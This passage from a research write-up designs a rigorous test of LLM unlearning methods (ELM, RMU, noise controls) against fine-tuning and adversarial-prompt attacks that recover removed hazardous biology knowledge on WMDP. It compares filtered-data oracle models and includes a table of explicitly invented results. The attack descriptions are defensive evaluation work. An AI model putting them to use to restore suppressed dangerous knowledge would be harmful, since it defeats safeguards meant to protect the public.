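Utility should be measured on both general text and text from neighbouring areas of biology, in proportions fixed before the experiment, because general text alone can miss damage to related knowledge. When Ataee and Triantafillou applied RMU to Llama-3.1-8B, perplexity stayed the same on Wikipedia text but rose about a hundredfold on texts from the same fields as the forget set. A noise control matched to RMU only on Wikipedia perplexity would therefore have contained no noise.

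The random change of the same size cannot also be matched on utility. By the curvature formula for weight noise, a random change of length ‖Δ‖ to n weights raises the loss by about

½ × ‖Δ‖² × tr(H)/n

where tr(H)/n is the average curvature. Training can find directions in which the loss rises much faster than average, so a random change of equal length will probably do little harm. This control tests whether ELM's direction is special, but it cannot show whether ELM's benefit is worth its cost.

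The random output target needs more training than it received in ELM's own ablation, where the random version kept a higher MMLU score than the full method. The test should also include two versions of this target, one with a fixed random vector and one with a new random vector for every token, because the model learns different things from each.

ELM lowered Zephyr-7B's MMLU score by only 1.9 points, and a model given only enough noise to match that drop would probably keep most of its hazardous knowledge. The recovery fraction is misleading when a model has lost so little of that knowledge, so accuracy after the attack is a better basis for comparison. The researcher should also run each method at several strengths, including noise heavy enough to bring the WMDP score down to ELM's.

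Some existing work comes close to these controls. *LLM Unlearning using Gradient Ratio-Based Influence Estimation and Noise Injection* (2025) includes one version that trains randomly selected weights and another that adds noise before training all the weights. The noise cut the overlap between the model's output and the forgotten answers from 0.084 to 0.072. But every version went through unlearning training, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of noise. Xiao and colleagues stopped unlearning when the loss on Wikipedia text reached a limit, but they set a different limit for each method, so the damage was not equal.

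One more check would test whether unlearning makes a model slower to relearn what was removed or slower to learn anything. After unlearning, the researcher would teach every model a set of harmless invented facts. If the ELM model learned these more slowly than the controls did, its slow recovery of virology would be weak evidence that the virology was gone.

### Testing on facts that the attack does not teach

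Deeb and Roger fine-tune an unlearned model on some of the forgotten facts, T, and test it on others, V, that are no easier to guess for someone who knows T. Training on T can undo a general tendency to withhold information about the subject, but it should not teach the model the answers in V. A method succeeds only if accuracy on V stays low under the best attack anyone can find.

They tested this mainly on Llama-3-8B with four sets of questions:

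- Years asks when events of the 20th century happened, such as Juan Carlos I becoming King of Spain.
- MMLU supplies questions from subjects with little in common, so that T and V cover different fields.
- WMDP-Deduped contains 785 of the 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions in WMDP. Deeb and Roger removed near-duplicates and questions that test a skill rather than a fact.
- Random Birthdays pairs invented names with random years of birth. No model could know these, so they first taught them to the model by fine-tuning.

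Each set had five parts of 157 questions, four for T and one for V. Unlearning used plain statements of the facts, while the attack and the test used multiple-choice questions, so a method could not succeed by suppressing one format. The unlearning methods were RMU, gradient difference and training on random incorrect answers. For the main results, Deeb and Roger chose settings that lowered accuracy on retained knowledge by at most 5%.

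Fine-tuning on T brought accuracy on V close to its original level for all three methods on Years, MMLU and WMDP-Deduped, with a recovery rate (a ratio of accuracies, unlike the recovery fraction) of at least 88%. The same attack also recovered most of the lost accuracy from the Zephyr-7B model released by RMU's developers. With a wider search over learning rates and training lengths, fine-tuning also raised the RepNoise model's accuracy to the original model's level.

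The result was different on the Random Birthdays dataset, where the recovery rate stayed high for RMU but was below 35% for gradient difference and random incorrect answers. Guessing alone gives a recovery rate of at least 25%, so these two methods may have removed most of the information. The attack had succeeded on an earlier version of the dataset that contained duplicate names with different birthdays, and correcting this error reversed the finding.

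Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes superficial changes that are easy to reverse. If so, benchmarks such as TOFU, which first fine-tune the model on invented facts, may make unlearning look more thorough than it is for knowledge from pretraining. In their benchmark study, Fan and colleagues also object that this fine-tuning makes the model worse at following instructions before unlearning begins.

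The protocol could still miss hidden knowledge if a method hid each fact in a different part of the model, because learning to reveal T might not help reveal V. Deeb and Roger tested a milder case. They taught birthdays to the first half of a model's layers, then trained only the second half to hide some of them, so the facts had to remain in the first half. Accuracy on the hidden birthdays fell from 98% to 35%, but fine-tuning on T quickly raised it to 83%.

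The protocol also applies only to facts, because skills such as programming do not divide into independent pieces. Skill probably accounts for much of what makes someone dangerous in a laboratory.

Xiao and colleagues have since used the same 80/20 split with a finer measure. They record the probability that the model gives to the correct option instead of counting correct answers, which can reveal partial knowledge even when the model ranks another option first.

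### Whether an attack supplies the answers

Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, dispute the assumption that recovered accuracy must come from the weights. They wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions about TOFU's invented authors and used Phi-1.5, which was released before TOFU existed. Fine-tuning it on 100 to 500 of these questions significantly improved its answers about other authors. The model had never read about those authors, so the questions must have contained clues to the answers.

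WMDP's questions contain similar clues. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that choosing the longest option answers 46% of the biology questions correctly. Fine-tuning on some of these questions could teach a model to do this, which would raise its accuracy on the others from 25% (chance) to 46% without any knowledge of biology.

This weakens the evidence from WMDP-Deduped, but it does not explain the results on Years, where every option is a four-digit number. Feng and colleagues also recount that fine-tuning an RMU model on only five retain-set samples raised its biology score from 29.9% to 62.4%. Choosing the longest option cannot explain much of that increase, because it would score far below 62.4%.

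Prompts might also contain some of the answers. The strongest automated search adds 100 tokens to each question. With a vocabulary of 32,000, a string of that length can hold about 1,500 bits, and Feng and colleagues estimate that 1,430 bits would be enough to record the answers behind a 55% score on about 1,300 questions. The string therefore has enough room for those answers, but the search used fewer than ten questions, so it had no access to most of them.

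Their follow-up experiment is more suggestive. They trained a copy of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on the WMDP biology test until it had memorised it, then used this copy and seven questions to search for a string. Adding the string to the questions raised the score of the ordinary model, which had not been trained on the test, from 39.9% to 53.8%. The string may have carried some information from the copy, but it could also have made a small model better at multiple choice. A string found without that copy would have been a useful control.

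The results also depended on how Feng and colleagues scored the model's answers. They compared the probabilities of the letters A to D, as is usual, and also the probabilities of each option's full text. Fine-tuning restored unlearned models to their original accuracy when answers were scored by letter, but not when they were scored by text, especially for models unlearned with NPO. With a hostile prompt, the score was 53.9% by letter and 26.3% when the model had to write its answer.

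A stronger test could even change the ranking of the methods. Feng and colleagues measured how short a prompt could be and still produce the right answer. When the model had to write the answer, RMU made biology and cybersecurity answers harder to obtain than they were from the original model, while NPO tended to make answers easier to obtain.

They propose that an evaluation should add as little information to the model as possible and should test the model in the ways that people will use it. In practice, they want researchers to state how much information an attack may add, report results in several formats, and treat any verbatim memory of the forgotten text as a failure.

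The amount of information in a fine-tuning set is hard to calculate, because a model learns only some of it. A more practical method is to run the same attack on a model that never had the knowledge. If that model's score rises by ten points, it learned ten points' worth of facts or test-taking tricks from the attack.

### A model trained on filtered data

O'Brien and colleagues have built such models for WMDP's biology questions. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, changing only the documents in the training data. Their strong filter removed every document containing at least two of 6,178 listed terms, such as "viral assembly". This removed 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training. The weak filter was the same in that stage, but in a shorter final stage it used a trained classifier to decide which flagged documents to keep.

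| Test | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| All WMDP biology questions | 52.8% | 39.9% | 41.2% |
| Questions that other models answered from the options alone | 73.3% | 49.1% | 56.8% |
| The other 868 biology questions | 43.2% | 34.7% | 33.9% |
| Biology questions with the options scored separately | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| MMLU | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |

These figures weaken the case for using 25% as the standard for successful forgetting. A model that had read almost none of the hazardous material still scored about 40% on the full test, so an unlearned model that scores 25% is probably doing worse than a model without the knowledge would. This could be because it avoids right answers or because it can no longer use the clues in the options. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) uses 25% only as a lower limit for WMDP's cybersecurity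 questions, because retraining the model was not feasible and a retrained one would probably score at least 25%.

The recovery fraction inherits the problem. Suppose someone unlearned the unfiltered model to 25% and an attack raised its score to 39.9%. The recovery fraction would be 14.9/27.8, or 54%, although the model would know no more than one trained on filtered data. A better measure compares all the models after the same attack:

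remaining share = (unlearned − oracle) / (original − oracle)

If the original model scores 70%, the oracle 45% and the unlearned model 60%, the remaining share is (60 − 45)/(70 − 45), or 60%. Anything a model learns from the attack itself also raises the oracle's score, so the measure does not count it as recovered knowledge.

The filtered models withstood much longer attacks than anyone had tried before. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned them on WMDP's biology forget set for 10,000 steps, or about 305 million tokens, and the models still resisted better than those protected by circuit breaking. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text had no effect on the filtered models' hazardous knowledge but quickly undid circuit breaking. The Wikipedia attack is an especially useful test because the text teaches little virology, so any hazardous knowledge that returns was probably still in the model.

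They also tested whether the filtered models scored low for lack of practice with multiple-choice questions. They trained the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered one further on about 99,000 documents of such questions, with the hazardous biology removed. Each model's accuracy on the 868 harder questions rose by about two points, so practice with the format explains little of the gap, at least in models that had already seen many such questions.

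O'Brien and colleagues pretrained the models under a $476,000 computing contract, and because the models are public, nobody would have to repeat that work. A researcher could apply ELM, RMU and the noise controls to the unfiltered model and use a filtered one as the oracle.

The oracle is imperfect because the keyword list missed about 2% of the hazardous documents in tests, so a few will have got through, and it also flagged many harmless biology papers. The gap between the models is only 8.5 points on the 868 harder questions, so a two-point error in the unlearned model's score would shift the remaining share by about 24 percentage points. The models were not trained for conversation, and they cover biology but not cybersecurity.

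### Attack budgets, tuning and repeated runs

Fine-tuning attacks have ranged in length from at most a few dozen steps, in the benchmark by Che and colleagues, to 1,570 steps, the figure O'Brien and colleagues list for Deeb and Roger. The new experiment should therefore plot each model's accuracy after perhaps 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 steps, using the learning rate that works best for the attacker. If two curves met at 1,000 steps, that would show that one method only delays recovery. A gap that lasted to 10,000 steps would be much better evidence that the knowledge had been removed.

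This test is feasible. O'Brien and colleagues' long attack took about 17 hours on two processors. Running it on eight models at six learning rates, with five repetitions of each combination, would mean 240 attacks, or about 8,200 processor-hours. Training one of their models from scratch took about 15,600 processor-hours, on slightly slower processors.

Picking the best learning rate biases the score upward. Deeb and Roger tried six learning rates, recorded the accuracy after each of six epochs, and reported the highest value. On WMDP, Xiao and colleagues reduce this bias by averaging accuracy over ten epochs at a time. Researchers could also address it by choosing the learning rate on half of the test questions and reporting the score on the other half.

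A stronger test would also need more questions. With 157 facts in V, the standard error of one score is about 4 points, so a 5-point difference between two methods could easily be due to chance. Rotating the groups through V so that all 785 facts are used would reduce the standard error to about 1.8 points. Testing every model on the same facts would further reduce the standard error of the difference between methods.

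A stronger test should average over several attacks, as Fan and colleagues did for sharpness-aware minimisation. It should also repeat the unlearning, because each new draw of the weight noise, or of the random vector in RMU, produces a different model. Five draws of each would show whether ELM beats noise in general or only a draw that happened to perform badly.

Equal tuning is probably the hardest requirement to meet. ELM beat RMU when ELM's developers tuned both methods, but lost badly when Zhu's group tuned them. Tuning can also leave a method with almost no effect. Ataee and Triantafillou tested 12 methods on Llama-3.1-8B and found that three hardly changed the model. They measured how much each weight's influence on the loss had shifted, and for these three methods the shift was less than 1.5% on every type of text.

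Researchers should give every method the same number of trial runs, and widen the search range if a method's best setting lies at its edge. They should also fix the rule for choosing the winning setting in advance. A rule based only on scores before an attack will favour settings that suppress knowledge well, so the tuning should include a short attack on questions that are not in the final test.

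### Reworded questions, written answers and newer models

A stronger test would include reworded questions, because an unlearned model can match an oracle (a model retrained without the hazardous facts) on familiar questions and still retain those facts. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) compared unlearned models with an oracle, first on the wordings used in unlearning and then on new ones. Models that had seemed adequate on the old wordings had a loss on the reworded facts about 2.8 nats below the oracle's. Testing on new wordings rejected 77–87% of the candidates from methods that train on a loss, including gradient ascent and NPO. Methods that edited the weights directly removed the facts in every wording but did more harm to retained knowledge.

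*Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) used a more varied set of questions and found the same weakness. All the methods it tested appeared to remove less of the targeted knowledge, and damage more of the knowledge meant to be kept, than an older test had indicated.

The final test should therefore include rewordings not used during unlearning or tuning for any method, and require written answers as well as letters. The original model must also be tested on each version. Scoring the options separately lowered even the unfiltered model's accuracy from 52.8% to 36.3%, on a slightly smaller set of questions, so a low score in a harder format does not by itself show forgetting.

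Most of the evidence on ELM, RMU and noise comes from models released in 2023 and 2024 with seven or eight billion parameters. Newer work has begun to use Qwen3-32B and Qwen3.5-9B, but it doesn't compare ELM with matched noise. Current models may behave differently. For example, a model that reasons at length before answering might work out a fact it can no longer recall directly, so the test should allow that reasoning.

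No oracle exists for these models, so the experiment needs two parts. The comparison with filtered data can use the public 6.9-billion-parameter models. A replication on a current model can use the T and V split and the noise controls, which do not require an oracle.

### What different results would mean

The table gives invented results for accuracy on V before and after the longest attack. In all of them, the original model scores 70% both times, and the oracle scores 40% before and 45% after. Each method loses two points of utility except where noted.

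| Case | ELM | Weight noise | Random output target | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% → 48% | 67% → 70% | 33% → 66% | Favours a principled target |
| B | 30% → 69% | 58% → 60% | 33% → 68% | Favours weight noise |
| C | 30% → 48% | 67% → 70% | 33% → 49% | Favours training on the forget set, with no benefit from the novice-like target |
| D | 30% → 69% | 67% → 70% | 33% → 69% | No method removes much |
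| E: ELM loses 20 points of utility | 26% → 46% | 67% → 70% | 33% → 66% | Decides nothing, because the damage is unequal |
| F: the attack stops after 20 steps | 30% → 35% | 67% → 69% | 33% → 45% | Decides nothing, because a longer attack might recover the rest |
| G: ELM also learns harmless facts slowly | 30% → 48% | 67% → 70% | 33% → 66% | Decides nothing, because ELM may resist all fine-tuning |

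In case A, the remaining share is 12% for ELM, 84% for the random target and 100% for weight noise. ELM and the random target differ only in the target, so the gap between them would be good evidence that imitating a novice helps remove knowledge.

Case B would be surprising, given what the curvature formula suggests about untargeted noise. Ataee and Triantafillou's code could help check this before the main experiment. It already estimates the curvature along each weight on WMDP's forget texts, neighbouring texts and Wikipedia, though they report only how much unlearning changes it. Adding up the original model's values over all the weights would give the traces in the formula.

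ELM beats weight noise by the same margin in cases A and C, so an experiment with weight noise as its only control would not show which case is true. In case C, a random target works as well as ELM's own, and ELM's advantage over weight noise comes from the rest of its training.

Case D would still be useful, because it would show that the choice of target makes no difference to removal at this level of utility. Any reason to prefer ELM would then have to come from its fluency or its behaviour before an attack. In case E, the researcher can weaken ELM or strengthen the controls until the damage is equal, and in case F, they can run the attack for longer. Case G is harder to resolve, because resistance to all fine-tuning might still have some value to a developer who publishes the weights, even if all the hazardous knowledge remains.
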